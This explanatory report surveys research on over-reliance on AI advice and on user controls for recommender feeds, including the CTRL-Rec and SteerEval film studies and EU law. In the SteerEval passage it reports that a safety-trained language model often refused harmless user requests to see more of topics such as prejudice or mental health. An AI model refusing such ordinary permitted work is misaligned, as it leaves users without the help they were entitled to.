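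Across all meals, the two approaches did about equally well, at 56% and 57%, which suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they did worse on wrong advice with the designs they trusted and preferred more. The gain in choosing the best replacement came mostly from people who enjoy mental effort. A company that tested the forcing designs by user satisfaction would probably have removed them.

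Buçinca and colleagues attribute over-reliance mainly to mental shortcuts, such as treating the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people also choose how much effort to put into checking the AI. They tested this in five maze experiments with 731 participants, varying how much effort it took to check a simulated AI and how much participants gained by doing so.

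On easy mazes, people over-relied about as much with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, the explanation reduced over-reliance, because checking it took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced over-reliance more. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for difficult mazes.

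These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people can't help deferring to an AI. They don't rule out mental shortcuts, which also save effort. Mazes are also an unusually favourable test for explanations, because a drawn route is easy to check.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score can show people which answers are worth checking, though it doesn't let them check any individual answer. Calibration alone doesn't make scores useful for deciding what to check. A system that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone find the errors.

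Suppose the system reports 90% confidence in 60 of its 100 answers and 65% in the other 40, and both figures are accurate. The first group contains 6 errors and the second contains 14. Someone who carefully checks only the 40 less certain answers can find 70% of the errors.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at a 2026 AI conference, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for 10 of the 20 puzzles.

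In eight cases, the AI's confidence label matched its accuracy, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. In seven the labels were reversed, and in five the AI reported medium confidence. Advice with matching labels raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points. Advice with reversed labels raised it by 2 points, which was not clearly different from zero.

Misleading labels increased both kinds of error. People who started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it for wrong advice, and the measure of this bias rose from 0.14 to 0.46. The measure for people who started with a wrong answer and rejected correct advice rose from 0.54 to 6.29. A value above 1 means the harmful response was more common than the helpful one, so low confidence in a right answer was especially damaging.

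People rated the advice as only slightly more useful when the labels fitted (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). The difference between high-confidence and low-confidence advice was larger (2.48 against 1.87). Satisfaction ratings would therefore favour a system that expresses high confidence.

The experiment's definition of calibration differs from the usual one, under which a calibrated system will sometimes be right when its confidence is low, as it was for 26 of the 40 less certain answers in the example above. Fregosi and colleagues therefore show mainly that confidence helps when it separates right from wrong answers. They also used different puzzles for the fitting and reversed labels, in a fixed order, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the puzzles were.

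Confidence scores set from user feedback will be too high if users have accepted some of the system's errors, as the staff did in the insurance example, and could persuade people to accept even more. Similarly, a model that estimates whether a programmer will accept a suggestion does not estimate whether the code is correct. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's poorly calibrated scores using separate labelled reviews. Operators should likewise correct their scores using independently checked cases, and do so again after each major update.

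### Asking people to answer first

One of the forcing designs in the meal experiment asked people to decide before they saw the AI's advice. This safeguard against copying the advice doesn't always work. Spillner and colleagues compared deciding first with seeing the prediction immediately, in a study that 298 people finished. The AI made predictions about 15 students and was wrong about 4. Within each version, some participants also saw an explanation that highlighted three facts about the student, such as grades or unpaid fees.

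Answering before seeing the prediction increased over-reliance. The odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high as when people saw the prediction immediately. Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance in either case. Reported trust was higher with explanations than without them when people answered first (3.34 out of 5, against 3.20), and lower when they didn't (3.09 against 3.25).

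The two experiments may have had different results because people could check the AI's answer more easily in one than in the other. Someone who disagrees with the AI about a meal can look at the photo again and perhaps notice rice that the AI missed, but someone who disagrees about a student can only reread the same grades, which don't settle whether the student will drop out. Spillner and colleagues observe that people who had put effort into a first answer were more open to the AI's suggestion afterwards.

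The explanations in the dropout study couldn't have exposed faulty reasoning, because the researchers fixed the predictions in advance and then used a set of rules to pick the three facts that best fitted each one. Only four predictions were wrong, so the result also depends heavily on those four students. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that an extra step will reduce over-reliance without testing it on the actual task.

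### Telling people about limitations

A short introduction to a system's weaknesses takes little effort and doesn't slow users down later. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the UK who were not medical experts. Each person judged 15 AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was a melanoma. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the image areas that had influenced it.

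The researchers gave each group a different introduction. One group received little information, and others saw examples of confident predictions, uncertain predictions or both. The last group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

This last group and the group that received little information differed in how closely their case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance, but only on three of six performance measures. Answers to a general trust questionnaire showed no significant effect after the researchers adjusted for initial differences between the groups. Whether the examples were encouraging or discouraging made no detectable difference.

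On average, which 15 cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust was calibrated, and the introduction added only 3%. Part of this gap arises because the researchers measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's performance. That performance differed between sets of cases, so two people who gave identical ratings could get different calibration scores. In the ratings themselves, the cases accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introduction added 5.4%.

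Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but participants never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. The study also measured only what people thought of the predictions, not whether they would follow them. Someone who knows that blur can change a prediction might sensibly take a second photo, which would be more useful than a lower trust rating.

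A warning is more likely to help if people can tell when it applies. The warning "This system can make mistakes" applies to every recommendation, so it gives users no reason to check one more than another. A warning beside a blurred photo shows users which recommendation is risky and suggests a remedy.

### Adapting explanations to the user's trust

One explanation may not suit everyone if some people trust a system too much and others too little. Srinivasan and Thomason varied the explanation according to each person's current trust. University-educated laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, with 20 to 30 people in each version of the experiment. In each of 30 rounds, participants answered, saw the AI's advice, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

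Doctors' trust strongly affected their next decision. When it was high, they switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When it was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

In the adaptive versions, people with trust below 5 saw an argument for the AI's answer, and people with trust above 8 saw reasons why it might be wrong. The supporting arguments reduced inappropriate reliance, the sum of over- and under-reliance, by 9% to 38% in moments of low trust. The counter-arguments reduced it by 19% to 36% in moments of high trust. Final decisions became 8% to 20% more accurate in those moments.

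Showing explanations every time worked less well, and constant supporting arguments even made the doctors' final diagnoses less accurate. The researchers suspect that people who always got an argument saw many misleading ones and stopped trusting the arguments.

The approach also worked with a real language model on the science questions. When trust was low or high, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. Under-reliance fell from 65.1% to 44.4% when trust was low, and over-reliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4% when trust was high.

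Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. A forced ten-second pause, with no new information, also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. But a message that the AI was "thinking" did little for people with low trust, and it was untrue, since the simulated AI did no additional thinking.

This method would be difficult to use in a product. The experiment relied on people rating their trust after every question and learning the right answer immediately. When the researchers tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, none of their methods identified moments of high or low trust well. Adding up over- and under-reliance also treats them as equally bad, which is wrong if a missed cancer does more harm than an unnecessary scan.

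A company that profits when users accept its recommendations has a reason to show supporting arguments to sceptical users and no counter-arguments to trusting ones. An auditor should therefore check that the system shows both kinds of argument, and users should know that it estimates their trust.

### When checking costs less than guessing

Most of these results fit the idea that an explanation helps when it makes checking a recommendation easy enough to be worth doing instead of guessing. Guessing, which includes accepting a recommendation because it looks plausible, takes almost no effort but sometimes leads to a serious mistake.

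Suppose a programmer expects 20% of an assistant's suggestions to be wrong, and each accepted error takes ten minutes to repair. A check that finds every error saves an average of two minutes per suggestion (20% × 10), so it is worthwhile only if it takes less than two minutes. Inspecting a test result for 30 seconds is therefore worthwhile, but spending five minutes verifying an explanation is not.

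If the programmer believes that only 2% of suggestions are wrong, a check seems to save just 12 seconds, so even the 30-second check no longer looks worthwhile. Misplaced trust can therefore lead the programmer to ignore a good explanation. The explanation also has to make using the AI less effort than writing the code alone.

Checking an explanation must also give a different result when the answer is wrong. People can quickly confirm that a highlighted sentence in a review contains praise, but a negative review can contain praise too, so this check can leave them more confident in a mistake. Longer explanations don't help if they only add more plausible statements.

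This explains why drawn routes helped in difficult mazes and why highlights in reviews helped little beyond confidence scores. It also fits the result with confidence labels, which can save effort by directing people to the doubtful cases. The adaptive explanations fit less well, because although a counter-argument may give a doctor a particular symptom to check, an argument for the AI's answer can work simply by offsetting distrust.

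Matschak and colleagues suggest why the same explanation can both help and harm. They asked 200 people to judge whether cars cost more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI that was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw which features had influenced each prediction. People who felt they understood the AI's reasoning tended to consider it more competent and to assign it more responsibility for the decision, and both attitudes were associated with following more wrong advice. When the analysis held those two attitudes constant, people who felt they understood the reasoning were less likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice.

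In standardised units, the direct association between perceived understanding and harmful changes of mind was −0.255, and the two indirect associations added up to 0.428. The total was 0.173, so people who felt they understood more tended to make more harmful changes of mind. The evidence for this chain is only partly experimental, because the researchers randomised who saw explanations but not how people felt about them. The explanations raised perceived understanding by only 0.192, so their implied effect on harmful changes through this route is tiny, about 0.03 (0.192 × 0.173).

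A coding assistant can meet the condition by running the relevant tests and showing the results beside its suggestion. A chatbot answering a question about a contract can quote the clause and link to it in the document, so that the user can see whether an exception follows. Before release, the operator should plant errors in some answers, then measure how many of the errors people find, and how quickly, with and without the explanation. If the explanation doesn't help people find more errors or find them faster, the operator should consider replacing it with a confidence score.

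### Matters of taste

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. Nobody knows in advance whether a particular person will enjoy a film, and only that person can judge. Fok and Weld acknowledge that some problems have no verifiable answer. The accuracy figures from mazes and diagnoses therefore don't apply to film recommendations, but the distinction between persuading and informing still does.

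An operator can measure whether an explanation helps people choose by asking them how much they expect to like a film after reading the explanation, then asking again after they have watched it. Suppose that, without an explanation, someone would expect to rate each of two films 3 out of 5, but will end up giving one a 4 and the other a 2. An explanation that raises both expectations to 4 makes the bad match as appealing as the good one. An explanation that raises the first expectation to 4 and lowers the second to 2 helps the person choose.

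Concrete details about a film are more likely than the label "because you watched" to help people rely on a recommendation when it is right. A viewer who learns that a film is three hours long, mostly silent and has an unhappy ending can compare these facts with their own taste. The label only shows that the system has linked the film to an earlier one, which the viewer may have hated. It can still help people notice a mistake in their viewing record, which matters more if they can edit the interests the system has stored.

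There is less direct evidence about recommendations that depend on taste. Bansal and colleagues mention a 2005 study of book recommendations as a possible case in which people with explanations did better than either the system or people alone. But the study did not compare the explanations with simpler information, such as the book's title or the system's confidence, so the explanations may not be why people did better.

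In matters of taste, the effort needed to check a recommendation varies widely. Someone can reject a short video after three seconds, so an explanation adds little. A holiday or a long novel takes much more time or money to try. Many recommendations also combine taste with fact. A diner can decide whether a restaurant sounds appealing, but whether a dish contains nuts is a question of fact, and the findings on over-reliance apply to it in full.

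Explanations based on taste also affect the data that the system learns from. If more people click on an item because of a label such as "popular with people like you", the ranker may treat the extra clicks as evidence that people like the item and show it more widely. The operator should record which explanation accompanied each recommendation and leave the explanation out for a random share of users. Comparing the two groups shows how many clicks came from the label, and later ratings show whether those clicks led people to things they enjoyed.

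## Letting users see and change what the system has learned about them

An explanation may show that a recommendation came from a mistake, such as an interest the user never had. The user then needs a way to correct it. When users skip an item or give it a thumbs-down, they can't see how the operator interprets that feedback. A visible control lets them see what the system has inferred, correct it and check whether the recommendations change. For example, someone who removes "football" from a list of their interests knows what they asked for and will notice if football videos keep appearing.

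*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) gives an example of why a system can't rely on behaviour alone. Someone whose friend is being tested for a serious illness spends two weeks reading and watching everything about it. The results are reassuring, but the illness may keep appearing in the person's feed. The system's log of what they read and watched is accurate, but it doesn't record why. Only the user can supply the reason, or say that it no longer applies.

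### Meta's controls in 2026

Facebook's older buttons let people react to a post but don't show what the system has inferred about them. According to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022), the buttons launched as "Show more" and "Show less" and are now called "Interested" and "Not interested".

Meta's Your Algorithm feature on Instagram shows users a list of topics the system has inferred they are interested in. Users can add or remove topics and tap one to see examples of the videos it covers, as Social Media Today reported when the feature reached all US users of Reels, Instagram's short videos. The examples help because a label like "fitness" could mean marathon training or diet advice. The topic controls now also cover Instagram's main feed and Explore page.

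Facebook added its own plain-language controls on 13 October 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that people can edit their topics or describe what they want in a chatbot prompt, and that the changes take effect immediately. When someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about the post. Their answer could show whether someone who rejects a cousin's post about a car wants fewer posts from the cousin or fewer posts about cars.

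According to Trattner, Meta uses large language models to interpret the written requests and combines those requests with the signals it already had. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, adds that topics a user has added get extra weight for a limited period. Some boost makes sense, because a new topic has little viewing history and would otherwise rank below older interests. But users need to know when the boost ends. Otherwise, someone who added gardening and later sees less of it can't tell whether the boost has expired or the system has inferred from their clicks that they don't like it.

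On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, people can ask to see more or less of a subject by writing a public post addressed to "Dear Algo". Each request lasts three days, and other users can repost it to apply it to their own feeds, according to PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Meta's examples include seeing more posts during a live basketball game and fewer about a television show the user hasn't watched yet. Three days is long enough for a game but too short for someone who wants a lasting break from a subject. Because the requests are public, they are also a poor way to ask for fewer videos about an illness.

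Topic lists also don't let users make requests about people. In a statement reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, acknowledges that the main feed on every major app now consists mostly of posts from accounts that users never decided to follow. A user who dislikes this may want more posts from the accounts they do follow, but they can't ask for that by adding or removing topics, because a friend's posts may be about anything.

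### Scope, duration and contradiction

Before building a control, the operator has to decide what each request will do and for how long.

| Control | What it is good for | What later clicks should change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Show less" button | A mild objection to one item | How strongly the system applies it | The press doesn't identify what the user disliked |
| Topic list | Removing one wrong or outdated interest | Nothing about a removed topic | The categories may not match what the user means |
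| Timed pause | A subject the user wants to avoid for now | Nothing until the pause ends | The user may forget the end date |
| Written request | Wishes that no menu covers | It depends on the request, so the system should state its interpretation | The system may misread it, or not know which items fit |
| Full reset | A record that is mostly wrong | Everything, as the system builds a new profile | It discards useful preferences too |

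Trattner points out that a person may want to see a topic less often, take a month's break from it or block it indefinitely. Platforms often don't distinguish clearly between these requests. TikTok, for example, states that its topic controls don't completely remove a topic. That design is reasonable if people are told about this limit when they make the choice.

The scope of a request can be just as ambiguous. A reader who wants to keep a local newspaper but see fewer disaster videos is asking about a source, a subject and a style of coverage. Trattner argues that changing recommendations should not affect followed accounts unless the user asks for that, and need not stop anyone from finding the newspaper's disaster coverage through search. The system should also show the user how it interpreted the request and what will replace the removed items, since removing a third of someone's feed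 means showing them more of something else.

The hardest choice is what to do when people's later behaviour contradicts their request. Suppose a ranker scores illness videos at 0.8 for the person with the sick friend, and the competing videos at 0.5. The person asks for less about the illness, and the system subtracts 0.5, leaving 0.3. If the system halves this penalty every week, the illness videos score 0.55 after one week and rank first again, even though the person has done nothing to bring them back. The videos would have returned sooner if the person had also read one related article in the meantime and the ranker had counted this as interest.

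Trattner proposes that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it, while softer "show less" requests can adapt to behaviour. This seems right, because people often pause or remove something precisely when their clicks misrepresent what they want, and letting those clicks override the request would restore the original mistake. People also change their minds and forget what they have blocked, so the system could occasionally check with them. For example, if someone excluded a topic in March and has searched for it three times this week, a short prompt could let them keep or lift the exclusion.

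After a full reset on Instagram, personalisation starts again from the user's later interactions, so a few careless clicks can bring back an interest they wanted to remove. People who only want to correct one inference are better off with a control that removes that inference and keeps the rest.

None of these controls changes the components that all users share. If a global update has made a ranker favour celebrity videos, a user who removes "celebrities" from their personal list may see fewer of these videos, but the ranker will still favour them for everyone else.

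### From a written request to a ranking

An ordinary ranker predicts whether a person will like or share an item, so it has difficulty with written requests. A request such as "funny and witty but not mean" could apply to millions of items, and nobody has labelled them for it. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, tested on films, for connecting written requests to this kind of ranker.

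1. A language model writes a varied set of requests, based on users sampled from MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings. The requests fall into ten categories, including passing moods, lasting preferences and aspirations for personal growth.
2. A second language model scores how well randomly chosen films meet each request. This produces 220,000 examples.
3. The researchers train two smaller models to reproduce these scores. One turns a user's request into a list of numbers and the other does the same for a film's description. Combining the two lists in the same way as matrix factorisation gives an estimate of how well the film fits.
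4. When a real request arrives, the system calculates its list of numbers once, compares it with the stored lists for all the films, and adds the result to the ranking formula.

The third step makes the method practical. Asking a large language model about every film would take about 87,000 queries per request on MovieLens, and billions on a large platform. CTRL-Rec needs only one language model calculation per request, because the films' lists are prepared in advance.

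Some systems let a user's request influence which items reach the shortlist. Many earlier systems use a language model only to reorder a small set of candidates. If a football fan asks for long history documentaries, reordering 500 candidates chosen from their football viewing may not help, because there may be no documentaries among them.

An item's usual score is a weighted sum of predictions, such as the chance of a like or a comment. CTRL-Rec adds the item's estimated fit with the user's request, multiplied by a control weight. In practice, Carroll and colleagues got better results by ranking all the films twice, once by predicted engagement and once by fit with the request, and then blending each film's two positions.

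In the user study, the control weight was 0.995. If the two weights add up to 1, one place in the request ranking counts as much as 199 places in the engagement ranking. Suppose film A is 10th for the request and 20,000th for engagement, while film B is 100th and 50th. A's blended position is 0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × 20,000 = 110, and B's is about 100, so B ranks slightly higher. Even with 99.5% of the weight on the request, the user's history can decide between films that fit the request reasonably well.

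Choosing the weight therefore means deciding how much users' words should count relative to their behaviour. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms usually set such weights through A/B tests, but suggest that users could set this one themselves. That may be better, because a company that judges its tests by watch time will tend to choose a low weight whenever users ask for things that would make them watch less.

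### What the film tests found

Carroll and colleagues first tested how far requests could move a person's recommendations. They picked two MovieLens users at random and tried to make the first user's top ten resemble the second's. One method used only filters for genre and decade. The other also had a language model compare the current list with the target, write a request, check the result and try again up to three times.

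Filters alone closed much of the gap. Adding requests closed about 30% of the remaining gap when the two users' lists were similar to begin with, and up to 45% when they were far apart. These figures are closer to an upper limit than to what people would achieve, because the researchers kept only the simulated user's best attempt. The simulated user could also see the list it was aiming for, whereas real users rarely know which ten films they want.

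The second test involved 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each spent eight minutes looking for films with filters alone and eight minutes with filters and a text box, in varying order. The recommendations drew on each user's own Letterboxd ratings.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (1–7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Control over recommendations (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
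| Satisfaction with recommendations (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort (1–7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

All the differences were statistically significant except those in effort and in films marked "Interested". The fall in films already watched is the most convincing result, because it doesn't depend on participants' impressions of a new feature. Some people used the box in ways that filters couldn't match, such as asking for a film both partners would enjoy. One participant started with a detailed request, then made it vaguer because she didn't want exactly what she had asked for.

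Carroll and colleagues conclude that written requests didn't reduce engagement, but with only 19 people, the test could easily have missed a moderate drop. Letterboxd users also tend to be film enthusiasts, who may find it easier than most people to describe what they want. Nobody used the system for long enough to see whether a request kept working.

The films made the task easier too. Most were well known, so the language models' training data probably covered them. In one of the paper's examples, a request for films with a green ogre returned two *Shrek* films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*. A user can see at once that only the *Shrek* films match, which would be much harder with unfamiliar videos.

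### Why "less" is harder than "more"

Another design gives the user a written profile to edit. A language model summarises the user's history in a paragraph, and a ranker uses this text to order the items. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested whether editing such a profile has the intended effect.

The researchers built each profile from 50 films that a MovieLens user had rated, then added a sentence asking for more or less of a topic. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked 100 films, half of which fitted the topic, before and after this change. The researchers tested 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies", for a total of 94 topics, each with ten users.

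The measure of success was the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen film on the topic ranks above a randomly chosen film that isn't. Requests for more of a topic raised the AUC by an average of 0.048, and it rose for 89 of the 94 topics. Requests for less lowered it by an average of 0.027, and it fell for 76 topics.

With 50 films off the topic, a change of 0.048 means that a film on the topic overtook 2.4 of them on average. After a request for less, it fell behind only 1.3 more. If the list started in random order, putting every unwanted film last would move the average one behind 25 more. For "the dog dies", the change was 0.001, or about a twentieth of a place, which is too little for someone who had asked not to see such films to notice.

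A faster type of ranker did worse. It turned the profile and each film's description into embeddings and put the most similar films first. After requests for less of a topic, films about it rose by an average of 2.4 places. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of a topic, even in a rejection such as "no war films", makes the profile more similar to films about it and so moves them up the ranking.

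CTRL-Rec also compares embeddings, but its models were trained on judgements of whether a film meets a request, which may help them handle words like "not". Zhou and colleagues used models without such training. Carroll and colleagues didn't report separate results for requests to avoid something, so operators who adopt this approach should test those requests separately.

Much of the weakness came from missing information. When the researchers labelled each film to show whether the topic applied, the effect of asking for less grew from 0.8 places to 8.6 for content warnings. A larger model would probably have more information about famous films, but no model can have information about the contents of a video uploaded this morning unless the operator analyses it first.

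Safety training caused a different problem. Zhou and colleagues had to leave out 53 other content warnings because the language model often refused the edit or badly misunderstood it. Refusals were most common for requests to see more of topics such as prejudice, graphic imagery and some mental-health subjects.

The edits did little damage to the rest of the profile. Among films that a request should have affected equally, the one the user watched next moved by an average of about three places at most. But Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether an edit keeps working as the user watches and rates more films.

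A change that only partly takes effect may be good enough for a preference, but not for someone avoiding a subject that distresses them. When a user asks to exclude something, the operator should use a filter based on checked labels and tell the user how complete those labels are. A weighted score is better suited to requests such as "a bit less of this".

### People who don't know what to ask for

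A text box helps only if people write in it. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) studied people who feel their feed has become repetitive but can't name an alternative. They interviewed 12 daily users of Chinese recommendation apps, and nine described this difficulty, including one who opened the search bar and just stared at it.

Twenty-eight people then used a feed in which about 80% of the posts came from two or three categories, such as food and fashion. For half the participants, a chat panel displayed "How can I help you?" and waited for a reply. For the other half, the system described the feed, for instance as 75% food and fashion, mentioned another subject they had paused on, and offered three or four options to click. It then replaced 20–30% of the posts at each refresh.

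Of the 14 people whose chat panel waited for them to open it, only seven did so in the first five minutes. Of the other seven, four said they hadn't known what to say and three hadn't noticed the icon. People whose system started the chat typed almost nothing and looked at 7.4 categories on average, compared with 4.1 for the other group. They didn't feel significantly more or less in control than that group.

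The difference in categories is partly due to the design, since the system added new subjects as soon as people clicked an option. The feeds were also artificially narrow, and each session lasted only minutes. But the description of the feed seems useful in itself. Several people hadn't realised how unbalanced their feed was until they saw the figure, and then they knew what to change. They also learned from the options what they could request.

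An operator could, with little work, add each topic's share of the past week's recommendations to a topic list. Users would learn much more from "Food, 41%" than from "Food", and if they asked for less food content, they could check a week later whether the percentage had fallen.

### Controls that don't work

Older controls have a poor record. Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use controls such as "See less often" buttons. They also cite work by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, which found that these controls are often ineffective when used. One person Xie and Qi interviewed said that marking posts "not interested" only brought more posts from the same category.

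An ineffective feedback button can be worse for transparency than no button, because it misleads people about how the system works. Without a button, they at least know that they have no direct influence. If someone rejects ten car videos and more keep coming, the person may decide that the app has little else to offer. If the videos become rarer for another reason, the person will credit the button and may assume from then on that their feed reflects their choices.

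A button that does nothing can also mislead the operator. People stop pressing it once they notice it has no effect, so complaints fall, which looks the same on a dashboard as growing satisfaction.

A topic list can fail in a less visible way. The ranker may use an embedding, a set of numbers representing the user's interests, while the list is only a readable summary of it. Deleting "cars" then changes the summary but may leave the embedding as it was, so the user could keep getting car videos even though the list looks correct.

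Operators can measure how much a user's request changes their recommendations by ranking the same candidates with and without the request, and showing the user only the ranking that applies it. Comparing the feed before and after the request can overstate the effect, because people tend to object when a topic is unusually frequent, and it might have become less frequent anyway. Suppose car videos make up 20% of someone's feed in the week before they object and 12% in the week after, which looks like a 40% cut. If the share would have fallen to 15% without the request, the request accounts only for the drop from 15% to 12%, a 20% cut.

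Ranking twice measures the immediate effect but not whether it lasts. To test that, the operator can create pairs of test accounts with identical histories, ask to exclude a topic on one account in each pair, and have both watch the same things for a few months. Some of the test accounts should occasionally click on the excluded topic, because that is when a weak control is most likely to fail. Trattner recommends checking whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, and whether people understand what has replaced it.

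Even controls that pass such tests will help only those who use them. Trattner warns that controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act has two articles on recommender systems. As Trattner summarises them, Article 27 requires the online platforms it covers to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to choose and change their preferred one directly. Article 38 applies only to platforms and search engines that the EU has designated as very large. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling.

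Neither article creates a general right to a full reset. The option under Article 38 also doesn't help someone who wants to remove one wrong interest and keep the rest, because it turns off all use of their profile. That person depends on whatever finer controls the platform chooses to provide.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further, recommending that platforms let children reset their feeds completely and permanently, and that feedback options have swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission takes them into account when it assesses whether platforms meet their duty to protect minors under the Digital Services Act.

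Adults may get similar protection later from the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission is still preparing. The Act is meant to address unfair personalisation, and Trattner wants it to require that explicit removals last, that users can suspend a single inferred interest, and that platforms explain how they select recommendations afterwards.

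## How correcting a system, and seeing it change, affects trust

Correcting a system can also change how much a person trusts it, and earlier research supports two opposite predictions. In studies of human decision-makers, people trusted a team leader more when the leader considered their input and less when the leader ignored it. This suggests that letting people correct a system should raise trust if the system responds. But in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Correcting a system might therefore lower trust by drawing attention to its mistakes.

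### Correcting errors in photographs

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) asked 153 online workers to review 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. A supposed AI had drawn boxes around human faces. In 18 of the photographs, it had missed a face or put a box around something else. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest.

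All participants judged whether the boxes in each photograph were right. About half also corrected the errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. The researchers had prepared all the boxes in advance, so the corrections had no effect on the system.

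People who corrected the system's errors thought it was less accurate and trusted it less than people who did not. The difference in trust was about 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The researchers had expected trust to rise if the system improved after people corrected it, but those who corrected it trusted it less whether its accuracy rose, stayed the same or fell. People did notice the improvement, since they rated the improving system as having changed for the better. Those who corrected it were also more confident that it had used their feedback than people who saw constant accuracy.

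Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting errors makes them more memorable. If someone spent 3 seconds on each of the 72 correct photographs and 15 seconds on each of the 18 wrong ones, the wrong ones would take 56% of the time, despite being only 20% of the photographs. People may also have disliked the extra work. The experiment can't separate these explanations from the effect of believing that the system was learning, because the same group corrected the errors, was promised updates and had to wait.

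### Separating the work from the promise of improvement

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), published in July 2026, reports three further experiments by the same researchers. The first tested the effect of correcting the system separately from the effect of being told it would update. The 107 participants saw the same kind of photographs, and the system's accuracy stayed at 80%. Some people only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes. Within each group, the researchers told some people that the system would update between rounds and others that their answers would go to researchers afterwards.

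Believing in the updates made no detectable difference to estimated accuracy (p = 0.676), trust or perceived change. But this is weak evidence that such a belief never matters, because people who had heard about the updates only slightly agreed that the system used their feedback correctly (an average rating of 4.71 out of 7).

Redrawing the boxes made people think the system had changed for the worse, compared with marking results as right or wrong. The type of feedback accounted for about 4% of the variation in their ratings of the change. Its effect on estimated accuracy fell just short of significance (p = 0.050), and it had no significant effect on trust. The abstract nevertheless reports lower trust and perceived accuracy.

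The new experiment therefore only partly supports the 2020 result. It also isn't fully independent, since the data for two of its four groups came from the earlier study. And it was fairly small, with about 53 people giving each kind of feedback, so a test would miss a trust gap as large as the 2020 one more than a third of the time.

The other two experiments used a classifier that predicted whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook. It was right 80% of the time and showed the five words that contributed most to each prediction. One group of participants reviewed its output without being promised any updates. A second group corrected its predictions and rated how relevant the words were. A third group did the same and also chose a better list of words. The researchers told the last two groups that the system would learn from their feedback, but again it did not.

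Among 144 online workers, the kind of feedback had no significant effect on estimated accuracy (p = 0.389) or trust (p = 0.431). Results were similar among 94 computer science students (p = 0.422 and 0.226). But the groups averaged only 48 workers and 31 students, so these results don't rule out a penalty as large as the one in 2020.

People's impressions of change were wrong in all three experiments. In the photograph experiment, participants thought the system was less accurate in the third round than in the first. In both text experiments, participants, including those who had heard nothing about updates, thought it had become more accurate. The second text experiment varied the order of the passages, so the order can't explain the apparent improvement. Operators should therefore be wary of treating users' reports of improvement as evidence that a system has improved.

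Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the different results to how subjective each task was. Whether a photograph contains a face in a particular place is a matter of fact, but people can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a passage as history. On this account, correcting an objective mistake reminds people that the system is faulty, whereas choosing words brings the system closer to their own way of thinking.

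The experiments did not test this directly, as the researchers acknowledge. Unlike the face detector, the text system also gave explanations. Identifying a passage's subject was as objective a task as locating a face, and people who corrected the subject showed no detectable loss of trust. All the participants had to give feedback, whereas users of real products can usually choose whether to give it.

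### When a little control increases use

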